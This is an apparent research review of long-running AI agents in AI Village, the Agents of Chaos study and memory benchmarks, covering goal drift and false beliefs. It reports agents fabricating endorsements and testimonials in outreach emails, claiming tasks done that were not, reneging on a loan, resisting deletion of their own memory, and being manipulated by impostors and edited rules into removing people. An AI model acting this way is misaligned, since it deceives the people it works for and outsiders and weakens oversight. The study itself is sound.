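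Unfinished work can also pull agents away from a new goal. In November 2025 the agents were supposed to be writing blogs, but *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post by Zack M. Davis on the forum LessWrong, reports that most of them were debugging a piece of software left over from October's poverty goal, apparently following o3's lead. The post also reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which had joined on 25 November, stuck to blogging and answered its readers. Claude Opus 4.5 was a stronger model, but it also had no notes about the poverty project, and its first few days are not enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

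**Gemini 2.5 Pro** kept its goal at first but believed it couldn't reach it. In the merchandise contest, which began on 26 June 2025, it never listed a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It blamed the computer, and after two weeks of believing itself trapped, it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The operators worked on its computer and talked to it until it accepted that it had mostly been missing the buttons. Its retrospective, AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, still refers to "catastrophic system failures".

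Gemini recovered its persistence but came to believe again that its computer was faulty, and it persuaded much of the Village that their computers were faulty too. In December 2025 the Village's director told the agents that their reported bugs were mainly user error. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini recorded this in its memory as having "fundamentally invalidated my entire operational framework". By the summer of 2026 it was documenting a supposed adversary and had stopped working on Village goals to fight it, until the other agents talked it out of this in the nine-minute conversation described earlier. AI Village reports that Gemini then resumed work on assigned goals, but was no better at them and now saw bugs everywhere instead of an enemy.

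Gemini accepted a correction three times in about a year, and a similar belief returned after at least the first two. Notes about misclicking don't make an agent click more accurately, and each new failure seems to support the old belief. The 2025 episode was mostly an error about the world, since Gemini still wanted to sell T-shirts. By 2026 the error had led it to take on a different task, which is closer to drift.

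### Reports that outran the work

The Claude models mostly stayed on task but misreported some of their work. Claude Opus 4 said it had completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Sonnet 3.7 reported sending emails and setting up an Instagram page for its shop, but a fan wrote in to point out that it had done neither.

During the gaming week, Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong although, in Tekofsky's account, it never matched any pieces. According to AI Digest's timeline, Opus 4.1 probably won the week by finishing that game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary of that week, and the documentation for AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* warns that the models writing such summaries can't see inside the agents' computer sessions. The summary probably repeated what Opus 4.1 had said in chat. Most people read the Village's history through these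 summaries, so they will find some of the agents' exaggerations stated as fact.

In the autumn of 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails within two weeks, first to charities about a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and then to journalists and podcasters about a word puzzle. Most of the emails contained falsehoods. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, turned the tool down in two replies. The agents then cited the charity as endorsing the tool and eventually claimed that it was deploying the tool globally.

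The puzzle emails show the change over time more clearly, because no misread reply set it off. Most of the agents began accurately and started making things up after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the puzzle as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 included testimonials from teachers who did not exist. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from its first email, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. The agents were still promoting the puzzle, as the operators had asked, so the goal they pursued had not changed. But most of them stopped keeping the emails truthful, a constraint that nobody had written into the goal.

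AI Digest wanted to know whether any of this was deliberate. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the team hadn't noticed any agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. The team then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it acts, and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did. The fabrications included fake web addresses and reports of actions the agent had never taken.

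That is about one summary in 1,700, but it isn't a rate of lying, because the review counted only stated intentions, and the operators found none behind the Claude emails. The summaries may also be unreliable. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model writes Gemini's summaries and adds its own voice. In one case, the summary called two rivals "smug bastards" while Gemini congratulated the successful agents in the chat. The 64 cases show that agents sometimes fabricate knowingly, but not how often.

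### Weeks of their own choosing

AI Digest sometimes lets the agents do as they like, at first during short holidays between goals and later as a goal itself. These periods should show what the agents pursue when they have no assigned task.

When free to choose their own goals, the agents often continued earlier work. In the holiday after the merchandise contest, agents spent two days trying to fix shops that offered each T-shirt in only one size. They spent much of a free week in August 2025 documenting supposed bugs. When left alone in October, they made generative art, news digests and a bot that fetched NASA's picture of the day. Other agents have sought philosophical conversations with humans. Over the Christmas period, the operators asked for acts of kindness, which left the agents nearly free to choose what to do. The agents sent thank-you emails that some recipients took for spam.

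In May 2025 the agents wrote a 160-sentence science fiction story together, then planned an event for 100 people to celebrate a new story. Days later, the operators assigned them the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. The operators seem to have taken this goal from the agents' own plan.

The agents' habit of agreeing with each other also showed when they were free to choose what to do. During an August holiday they planned a scavenger hunt for humans. Kozobarich describes how, in five minutes of mutual praise, the plan grew to include buried time capsules on several continents, environmental sensors and a world collage, while o3 drew up a flowchart for the data. The agents then lost two days because they couldn't share a working link to a form. None had set out to build a global logistics project, but each addition made sense given the one before. The group's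 goal, which nobody had assigned, shifted too quickly for any agent's notes to have changed.

### Humans, test subjects and owls

Early in 2025 some agents mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend their own events and experiments. That had changed by June 2026, when the Village held a live event in San Francisco, with a human organiser to sign contracts and run errands. One agent, Claude Opus 4.8, told the audience that the programme felt cautious because the agents "genuinely can't see the room". AI Digest (2026) adds that three agents shown a coat hanger on camera each confidently misidentified it. The event drew 15 people, compared with 23 for the story performance the agents had organised in 2025.

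Late in 2025, agents more often reasoned as though they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro suspected it was being tested, wanted to make sure it was "a 'good agent'", and believed it was operating in a simulated 2025. Kozobarich and Horwitz link this to the Gemini 3 models' reluctance to accept that time has passed since their training data ended. During a chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro also seemed to think that its computer was operated by a human who was growing slow and needed coffee.

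The suspicion has some basis, since the Village is an experiment, strangers watch it, and someone sets the agents a new exercise most weeks. But the agents are wrong to conclude from being observed that none of it is real, because their emails reach real people. Tekofsky describes Gemini 3 Pro as persisting through setbacks, unlike its predecessor, so the belief evidently didn't stop it working. The published episodes don't show whether the belief made it more careless towards outsiders.

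Some of the agents' talk of simulations may come from errors in how they keep notes. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory contained a long list of discussion threads to avoid, to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, traced this to the observation that agents on some websites were talking in circles. Gemini had listed the threads so it wouldn't waste time on them, but when it compressed its memory, the recorded reason changed to protecting its sanity.

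In October 2025 AI Digest asked every agent to build a personal website. Five published theirs without help, and Sonnet 3.7 had to build Grok 4's. The sites reflected identities the agents had developed over months in the Village. For comparison, Tekofsky describes agents with fresh memories that received a similar request. One of them, o3, invented a human named Alex Doe and built the site about that person. This single case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that an agent's account of who it is comes largely from its notes, and that a model without notes may make up a plausible one.

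The weights contribute too. Three weeks before the websites, the agents took personality tests, and the two Claude models got the same type and very similar profiles despite having separate memories. This similarity makes it harder for an agent to keep track of which agent it is. *The Best Lack All Conviction* points out that Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been in the Village since October, published a post in late November about being new there. Haiku appears to have copied Opus 4.5's introduction. Davis suggests that when a Claude model reads that "a Claude" did something, it can't reliably use the version number to tell which Claude it was.

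By June 2026 the agents' main subject had become themselves. In a week when the operators' goal was "Surprise each other!", Opus 4.7 wrote a bestiary describing each agent as an animal, with itself as an owl in a library at closing time. Opus 4.5 said it was a river otter. Others wrote portraits of one another, a quiz on the Village's history and a poem made of old chat messages. Weeks later the Claude agents still used their animal names, which AI Digest describes as playful. The nicknames show how easily an invented trait can persist in the agents' notes, even when no agent believes it literally.

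### Newer models

Tekofsky's review of 2025 compares models from the start and the end of the year:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 left goals for spreadsheets and invented resources such as a phone and a budget | GPT-5.2 had done neither |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro despaired and often gave up | Gemini 3 Pro kept going and expressed no distress |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 played 8 chess matches and made 8 museum exhibits | Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 and made 18 |

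The Anthropic row is the fairest comparison because both models were doing the same tasks in the same weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had spent far less time in the Village than o3, and early assessments can change. In September 2025, soon after GPT-5 arrived, Tekofsky thought it had so far avoided its predecessors' faults, though she said it was too soon to tell. The February 2026 review listed GPT-5 with o3 among the agents that neglect goals for weeks. GPT-5.2 may deserve its better report, but a few weeks of observation are not enough to confirm that.

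Kozobarich and Horwitz also saw Gemini 3 Pro less favourably. They agree that it was more competent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but describe it as paranoid in its own way and as treating the Village as a battlefield. An agent can stop sounding unhappy without understanding its surroundings any better. The review itself cautions that the stronger models often become less effective once they have done the most obvious tasks.

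In spring 2026 AI Digest repeated the charity goal with newer models and a similar number of hours. The 2026 agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they raised $510, compared with $1,984 in 2025. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to less interest from humans. Viewers had been the chief donors in 2025, but by 2026 they could no longer join the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI agents was less of a novelty.

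The agents' own choices also mattered. They had just spent a week talking to AI agents outside the Village, and they kept directing most of their appeals to other AIs. Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what was happening, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox. Kozobarich says the agents feared humans wouldn't trust an AI-run appeal, and put more work into proving where the money went than into finding donors.

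The agents kept fundraising as their stated goal throughout, but they spent their time on work left over from the previous week or on substitutes for fundraising, much as o3 had with its spreadsheets. AI Digest, with good reason, had restricted contact with humans after the emails of 2025, and agents now need approval before they approach anyone. This rule caused some of the shortfall, so the total raised is weak evidence of whether 2026 models hold a goal better or worse than earlier ones.

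### A loan in the dataset

In 2026 AI Digest released nearly all of the Village's records to researchers who apply for access. The documentation lists about 123,000 chat messages, 1.14 million computer actions with screenshots and 165,000 memory entries. The release omits the exact prompts but includes a dated log of changes to the scaffold. Without this log, researchers could mistake the effect of a new operator instruction for a change in an agent. The documentation also advises researchers to treat an agent's narration as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

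*Exploring the Mechanisms Behind Opus 4.6's Refusal to Pay Back Its Loan* (Torn and Chan, 2026) uses these records to trace a single decision by one agent. Claude Opus 4.6's individual goal was to maximise its balance on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money called mana. In July 2026 a human user lent it 5,000 mana at 3% a month, and it promised to repay. Other users opened a market on whether it would repay, placed bets, and then sent the agent offers and advice that suited their bets.

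Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned that repaying would lower its balance and that nobody could enforce the debt, but it mostly planned to repay, and it sold its main position to prepare. On 6 August a user who had bet against repayment drained Opus 4.6's account from 1,768 mana to about 3, returned the money 11 minutes later, and afterwards called this a test. Another agent, GLM-5.2, whose goal was to maximise AI wellbeing, began to describe the humans' messages as a pressure campaign. Opus 4.6 listed GLM-5.2 as trusted and mentioned it increasingly often in its notes. After a suspicious email reached a third agent, the words "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE" appeared beside the loan in Opus 4.6's memory. When a user then gave it 5,010 mana to settle the debt, it wrote that it was keeping the money because its goal was "to maximize, not repay".

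A separate instance of Opus 4.6, working from summaries of these logs, said the agent defaulted because its goal had consumed its judgement. Torn and Chan think the agent fell back on the goal as a reason after several people had tried to manipulate it and its peers had fed its suspicions. Their best evidence is that it also ignored an offer of 10,000 mana for not repaying, which an agent intent only on its balance had good reason to accept. However, the agent had judged that offer "almost certainly fabricated", which weakens this evidence. They concede that it might have defaulted anyway, that they saw only summaries of its reasoning, and that no second person checked their data labels. They plan experiments that remove one note at a time.

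This is close to the reverse of goal drift as the term is used here. By the end, Opus 4.6 was following the letter of its assigned goal more closely than it had in July, and it had abandoned a promise to do so. The case is also a reason to be wary of asking an agent why it changed, because the instance that gave the tidy explanation had read only summaries.

*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, uses time-stamped records to dispute a draft post in which Village agents wrote that someone had impersonated Opus 4.5, the agent that had relayed many of the humans' messages. *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), which is machine-written and also uses the dataset, reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 raised its own outreach score while its logs showed no replies from outside.

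### What one Village can settle

AI Digest describes the Village as a field experiment and asks readers to be cautious about generalising from it. With one instance of each model, Tekofsky can't say, for example, whether a fresh instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also come to blame its computer.

The agents also influence each other. Strong models lose time because of weaker ones, and in the worst case every agent lost more than eight hours to o3's non-existent contact list. But in the gaming contest, agents that copied others' choices scored higher than they would have alone. A single agent given a Village goal by AI Digest was typically about as effective as the whole group. AI Digest hasn't published a similar comparison of how agents' goals or self-descriptions develop alone and in a group.

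Operators also send one to four steering messages in a typical week, sometimes because the agents have strayed far from the goal, though the operators often let them stray to see what happens. Software nudges idle agents. AI Digest removed o3 after it had repeatedly given false information for months, so the agent that departed most from its goals is missing from the later record. Each new goal also cuts short any departure from the previous one, or at least gives it a new starting point. Without these interventions, agents would probably drift further than they did in the Village.

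Steering doesn't always work, however. In a 2026 game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, the others voted out an agent after a technical failure. An operator explained the next day that the failure had been genuine. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand.

To check its own setup, AI Digest added a second instance of Claude Opus 4.5 that worked in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Over four months, the operators noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. Binksmith concludes that the Village's scaffold probably isn't holding the models back much compared with the best general-purpose alternatives. This makes it less likely that the agents fail at their goals simply because AI Digest gave them poor tools.

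The operators compared how well the two copies performed but reported nothing about whether their goals or self-descriptions diverged, so the comparison doesn't show that a second copy would develop the same habits. The copies also differed in both scaffold and memory, and either could have caused a difference between them. They were also in the same Village, where the Claude Code copy wrote a history document that sympathetically retold the agents' dispute with the operators over a missing file. Copies that read the same chat and stories may come to resemble each other for that reason alone. Researchers can still compare what the two copies wrote about themselves, because the dataset contains about 245,000 messages from the minority of agents that used the Claude Code scaffold.

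## What accumulated notes and summaries did to agents' beliefs

A Village agent starts each session with the notes it wrote in earlier ones, and it seldom has a reason to doubt them. Kozobarich quotes the agent DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." Notes can mislead an agent through loss (a fact disappears), hardening (a conclusion is kept but the doubt about it is dropped), or inflation (a claim grows with each retelling).

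Lost information is the easiest memory problem to repair. Luna's handbook, for example, was still in storage and turned up in a search. An agent whose note has become exaggerated or too certain has less reason to search, because it already seems to have the answer. Kozobarich observed that Village agents often catch a false memory within a session by checking their action logs. But after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, and agents in later sessions treat it as settled.

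### How a doubt disappears

Take a note such as "the order form is broken, unless I misclicked". Suppose, purely for illustration, that each time the agent rewrites its memory it keeps the words about misclicking with probability 0.95. The chance that they are still there after n rewrites is then:

0.95^n

If an agent keeps 95% of the caveats each time it rewrites its notes, a given caveat has about a 49% chance of surviving 14 rewrites and an 8% chance of surviving 50. If the words "the order form is broken" have a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, they survive 50 rewrites about 60% of the time. Most of the notes that still contain those words would then blame the form outright. Once the doubt is gone, later rewrites have nothing to restore it from.

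Both probabilities are invented, and 50 rewrites is probably more than most Village agents have made. AI Digest's *o3*, a page about that agent, reproduces its last memory, which o3 titled "CONSOLIDATED v7" after more than seven months in the Village. If the number counts full rewrites, a caveat with a 0.95 chance of surviving each one would have survived all seven about 70% of the time, so the gradual loss of caveats poorly explains most of what o3 came to believe. Doubts more likely disappear at the start, when an agent condenses some 40 actions into a short note and leaves out its uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle".

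### Thirty-seven errors and one correction

Tekofsky attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief that its computer was faulty to the number of interface errors recorded in its memory. An agent with 37 interface errors on record expects its next misclick to be another one, and records a 38th. When a human explains that the interface is fine, that adds only one line to the memory, and an agent asked to shorten its memory will probably keep what comes up most often.

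The 37 entries are also weaker evidence than they look. Gemini had mostly clicked in the wrong place and assumed a fault, so the list mostly repeats the same untested assumption. The assumption was sometimes right, though. According to AI Digest's timeline, in September 2025 the agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported, but at least one other agent could reproduce each of the rest.

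AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), an account written by a model, gives a larger count for the following summer. In the week before the other agents talked Gemini out of believing in a hostile adversary, it had documented "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times. The other agents asked it to run two ordinary checks, fetching a web page and simulating a software installation, and both worked. Gemini's theory was that something was blocking its network, so a single success was evidence against all 58 entries, which reassurance alone could not have been. Gemini withdrew the theory in writing.

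Gemini kept the habit that had produced the entries. As of November 2026, according to AI Digest's page on the agent, it still blamed its tools before checking and retracted its claims only when someone showed it logs. By then its memory described it as a writer who had "transitioned into an engineering role", a history it could know only from its notes.

An agent's notes can also record a correction without its source. When the Village's director told the agents that the bugs were mostly their own mistakes, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce them, and the volunteer couldn't. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini then credited the discovery in its memory to its own rigorous testing and left out the director. Like Claudius after its invented meeting with Anthropic security, Gemini now had a correct conclusion based on a false history. The next time the director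 corrected it, its notes would have no record of him being right when it was wrong.

### The contact list

While the agents were preparing their live story event in 2025, o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that had never existed. The other agents agreed with o3 until all of them believed in the list, and they spent more than eight hours on it.

Tekofsky traces such inventions to a habit of filling gaps. In one test, o3 started with a fresh memory, got stuck opening a Twitter account, and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. These do no harm while the note still calls them made up, but Tekofsky suspects that o3 drops the label when it later shortens its memory, after which the placeholder looks like any other fact. She checked how often Village agents invent data and then forget that it is invented, and reports that o3 did it a lot and the others did not. She gives no figures.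 She shows o3 labelling some data "synthetic" in its memory, but doesn't follow any single item from labelled placeholder to believed fact.

The other agents had never seen the list, only o3's messages about it. Once each of them had mentioned it in chat or in its notes, an agent looking for confirmation would find several sources that all went back to o3.

o3's last memory gives its time in the Village as about 587 hours, while AI Digest counts 520 active hours, though the two may have counted differently. The memory also shows a change in how o3 described its purpose. Earlier that autumn, in a week when the agents gave each other therapy, o3 had said its weakness was a tendency to "over-diagnose 'external bugs'" instead of questioning its approach. By the time it retired on 28 November, its memory said that part of its mission was to preserve proof of "multi-container divergence", apparently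 a theory that the agents' machines showed them different versions of the same files. Despite its earlier self-criticism, o3 had made an explanation for its troubles part of its mission.

### From a refusal to 100 million beneficiaries

The claim about Heifer International began with two clear refusals. One went to Claude Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in reply to their emails about the benefits tool. Opus 4.1 read its reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a charity which had politely declined must have read and reviewed the tool. The claim then grew in emails and chat messages, shown here roughly in order of strength:

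| Version of the claim | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Heifer declines | Heifer's two replies |
| Heifer declined, but reviewed the tool | Sonnet 4.5's reasoning |
| Heifer "validated" the tool, which counts as "social proof" | Sonnet 4.5's message to the other agents |
| Heifer's senior director tested the tool | An email from Sonnet 4.5 |
| Heifer has fully adopted the tool | An email from Claude Haiku 4.5 |
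| Heifer is deploying the tool globally | An email from Opus 4.1 |
| Heifer uses the tool to check eligibility for more than 100 million people and has cut screening time by 90% | Emails at the end of the campaign |

Kozobarich, who reports the last version, thinks a refusal may have been an automatic reply, in which case nobody at Heifer had looked at the tool. Some details came from real events that the agents attributed to the wrong party. For example, Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but o3 had run that test.

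Opus 4.1 had not forgotten the refusal. Tekofsky looked in its memory, which the scaffold includes in every prompt, and found both its own record of the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. She calls this doublethink. The claim may have had more influence than the refusal because the agents' notes also described the supposed validation as something to put in all future outreach, while the refusal was only a past event.

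An agent can therefore inflate a claim even with the accurate version in front of it, particularly in an email meant to persuade. Inflation doesn't require many rewrites of memory either. The whole campaign took place during the poverty goal, which began on 20 October 2025 and ended within two weeks.

### A missing document and a disputed vote

In August 2025 the agents couldn't find the Environment Matrix, a spreadsheet that held data for their worldwide scavenger hunt. They asked the operators, who couldn't find it either. The operators remembered the 93 contacts and concluded that the agents had imagined the file. The agents remembered working on it and thought the operators were gaslighting them. o3 spent days scrolling through a version history for a document from 15 August.

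Tekofsky later reported that the file existed, but that it had been impossible to find because o3 had forgotten to name it. She apologised on the operators' behalf for an honest mistake. They had judged the claim by o3's record, which was reasonable but led them to the wrong conclusion. The agents were right that the file existed, but they had misjudged the humans' motives.

Later accounts repeated both mistakes. A history of the Village by the copy of Opus 4.5 that runs on Claude Code described the dispute as a formative moment, when agents chose to trust "their collective experience over official pronouncements". Kozobarich, writing in 2026, says that the agents hallucinated the document, which is what the operators first believed but later corrected. Her more general point still holds. The agents' logs showed that they had searched for the file and argued about it, but this doesn't establish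 whether the file existed.

An agent that recalls this episode has some reason to doubt the next correction. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that the agents once falsely convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them for two months.

The 2026 sabotage game produced a clearer failure, because the operator had told the agents that the technical fault reported by the agent called Claude Code was real. After they let their vote against Claude Code stand, one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues" and left out the operator's explanation. Anyone who read only that entry would reasonably distrust Claude Code from then on.

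In the same game, Sonnet 4.5 posted a progress update that revealed it was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 noticed, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped log. Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents then couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading "unverified information". Better note-taking would not have helped, because the group had an accurate record that day and abandoned it when one member confidently denied it.

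### Agents of Chaos

The Village's operators write each agent's basic instructions, and the agent can change only its memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could rewrite both, including their own names and rules. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that keeps an agent's character, identity, operating instructions and long-term memory in separate text files, which the agent can edit. The scaffold adds these files to the prompt at every turn. Each agent also had an email account and its own virtual machine, and talked to people on Discord.

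Published counts of the agents and days differ because they cover different things. The paper describes six agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers tested them for two weeks, but the paper's timeline runs from 2 to 22 February 2026 because one of the eleven main case studies took place after the two weeks. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a dashboard on the project's website, covers 22 days but only Ash, Doug and Mira. It counts 707 edits to their text files, 71 of them to the main memory file, in 335 sessions.

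The researchers set out to make the agents fail, so the cases show what can happen, but not how often. Most of what the agents did followed a human's instruction. The scaffold woke them every half hour to see whether anything needed doing, but they rarely gave themselves work. According to the dashboard, though, Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of a social network for AI agents without any researcher asking for it.

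Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them. One objected and rejected each remedy as too little. Ash deleted the names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. It first offered to delete its whole memory file as well, but then refused, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". It still refused when another agent argued that losing one's memory is not death. By Hao and Ho's definition, Ash identified with its notes, and under pressure it gave up its place on the server more easily than the file. When its owner told Ash that the server was its own and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone, Ash immediately dropped its promise to leave.

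Ash's attachment to its memory had withstood criticism, but less than a week later it overwrote the same file, and changed its name and character, on the instructions of a researcher posing as its owner. Ash had caught this impersonation in an earlier conversation, but its suspicion did not carry over to the new one. The dashboard shows Ash renamed Amber, with a second version of the memory saved ten minutes after the first, while the impostor was still in control. Ash got its name back in a later recovery session, but the dashboard records no rewrite of the main memory file in that session. Ash may therefore have had its original name but altered notes for a time, much as in Tallam's experiment.

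Another researcher persuaded Ash to draw up rules for the group with him and to store a link to them in its memory. He could still edit the rules, so their content changed while the note in Ash's memory stayed the same word for word. Ash refused the new instructions about half the time. After the researcher reworded them, it complied in every case, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also passed the rules to other agents without being asked. None of this served its owner, so for a while Ash was pursuing a goal far from its assigned one. The cause was an outsider editing text that Ash treated as its own memory, rather than drift through accumulated notes.

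Ash also misdescribed its own memory. After deleting the researchers' names from its files, it told one of them that the record was gone, but the names were still in the current conversation, as a second researcher soon showed. Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which an agent said a task was finished when the state of the system showed it was not. Agents write their notes from reports like these, so the notes can be false before any summarising begins.

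Agreement between agents offered less protection than it seemed to. Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone claiming to be their real owner, and Mira praised the "good redundancy" of two agents reaching the same view. Both, however, had checked by asking the account that the email said was compromised. They were right, but if that account had really been stolen, both would probably have been fooled. The Village's contact list had the same weakness, because several agents believed information that came from a single source.

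### Stale facts in full view

These cases leave open how much of the trouble comes from poor notes and how much from poor reading of good ones. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) separates the two. It defines state drift as a failure in which the relevant fact is in the agent's context, but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. The term concerns facts and is unrelated to goal drift. For example, a user says that a project has 1,600 annotators and so needs five external ones. If the 1,600 figure later changes and the agent still plans for five, its state has drifted.

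To rule out retrieval errors, the team used a version of an existing memory test that puts every needed fact in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Model judges called a failure drift only after ruling out every other explanation, such as a badly formatted answer or a slip in reasoning about the correct value. Judges from two model families agreed that 16 of the failures were drift, which is 44% of the failures and about 5% of all questions.

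The judges' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.67 between two passes of judging (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but only 0.37 with GPT-4o, a judge from another model family. Human annotators found less drift than the models did, so Fan and colleagues treat their drift rates as upper limits. The judges agreed hardly better than chance on why the outdated value had prevailed.

The team therefore built 234 conversations in which the cause was known in advance. Each is a sequence of updates that a program can replay to compute the right answer. Simple rules such as "trust the most frequent value" produce the wrong answer a careless reader would give. With the whole conversation in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer 15% of the time. The shorter conversations are only about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) long, so lack of space can't explain the low score.

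This bears on the Village's practice of adding new notes below old ones, which leaves outdated and current statements side by side for the agent to choose between. Opus 4.1 had both versions of the Heifer story in its memory and chose the wrong one. Gemini's list almost exactly matches a failure type that Fan and colleagues built in and call salience, in which the valid fact is present but the agent follows a statement that comes up more often.

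### False memories from a group

The Mandela effect is a false memory that many people share, such as the belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested 13 models for it with 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then joined a discussion in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer. It then answered again, either with the discussion still in view or later, alone, from a short summary of it. Answering from the summary imitates memory consolidation.

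The measure is the share of questions that a model got right alone and wrong after the discussion. With a group of agents that had no special roles, the results for four of the models were:

| Model | Discussion in view | Alone, from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

The false belief weakened after the summary in 12 of the 13 models, and in GPT-5 it almost disappeared. It grew stronger only in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest. So summarizing doesn't always strengthen a false belief, and it sometimes reduces the effect of pressure from the conversation.

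Xu and colleagues give more prominence to a second kind of group, in which five agents played roles such as an authority or a doubter who is later persuaded. In these groups, the rate fell from 64% to 56% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 31% to 1.67% for GPT-5. The 1.67% figure is hard to accept. GPT-5 got 17.63% of the questions wrong when it answered alone, so a shift of 1.67% would put its errors at no more than about 19%, but the paper reports 39%. Most of the other models show a similar mismatch in that condition. The results for the groups without roles are consistent, and they support the same conclusion about GPT-5.

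The experiment used questions whose answers a model could have learned in training, so it could return to those answers once the group was gone. But a Village agent could not have learned in training whether o3 had a contact list. GPT-5, the most resistant model in the experiment after a summary, sent seven outreach emails in the Village, and Tekofsky found the same invented Heifer endorsement in them.

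### Which remedies researchers have tested

Xu and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. One told the model to settle on its own answer first and justify any departure from it. The other told it to examine the discussion for signs of manipulation. For GPT-4o in a group without roles, the shift fell from 46% to 18% with the first set and 27% with the second. They also retrained models on examples of resisting false stories. Llama 3.1 8B became much better at resisting them, but then abandoned correct answers 38.5% of the time even when the other agents were right. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that to 1.1% and kept most of the resistance. They report an average reduction of 74% across their defences.

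Telling an agent to trust its own knowledge works better for general knowledge than for a long-running agent's past, because what it knows about its past consists of the notes in question. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had followed that instruction, it would have trusted the adversary.

Fan and colleagues tested StateMem, a memory system that splits a conversation into separate statements, marks those that a later one replaces, and flags anything that depended on them. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy to 36%, against 21% for the best alternative. Marking replaced statements brought the largest gain. A lighter version, which makes a model write out how each relevant value changed before it answers, added 32 to 67 points to six other systems. Judging by a comparison with an equally long prompt without that structure, 15 to 32 of those points came from the structure itself. The researchers warn that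 StateMem's design mirrors the traps in their own test, so these gains are probably an upper limit. StateMem also did little to reduce salience errors on the weaker of the two models it ran on, so it may not help much when an agent's memory holds 37 wrong entries and one right one.

The closest thing to a field test is the Village's intervention with Gemini, in which two checks against the outside world changed a belief that had built up over weeks of notes. The intervention involved one agent on one afternoon, with fifteen models helping.

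Other proposals remain on paper. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* recommends checking each new note for consistency before storing it, and letting old notes fade. Its conceptual design gives a note the weight

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved the note, and η and κ set how quickly and in what pattern it fades. The agent discards notes whose weight falls below a threshold. This should clear out stale facts that nobody uses. Gemini consulted its record of hostile attacks every day, however, and would have kept it fresh, while a correction that it never looked up would have been the note to fade.

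## Simulated shops and towns

Researchers can start a simulated shop five times from the same point, or give it to five different models, and see how much the runs differ before trying to explain any one of them. Anthropic can't rerun the spring 2025 episode in which Claudius claimed to wear a blazer. If runs with identical starts end very differently, one strange ending is weak evidence of how agents tend to drift, but a change that recurs across runs looks like a trend.

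### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs simulated a shop before it ran a real one in an office. Its *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent found wholesalers through a search engine, ordered by email, waited days for deliveries, and instructed a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from prices, weather, day of the week and product range. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save information in a scratchpad and two databases. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

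Each model had five runs. One human with no prior knowledge of the task also played, for five hours.

| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
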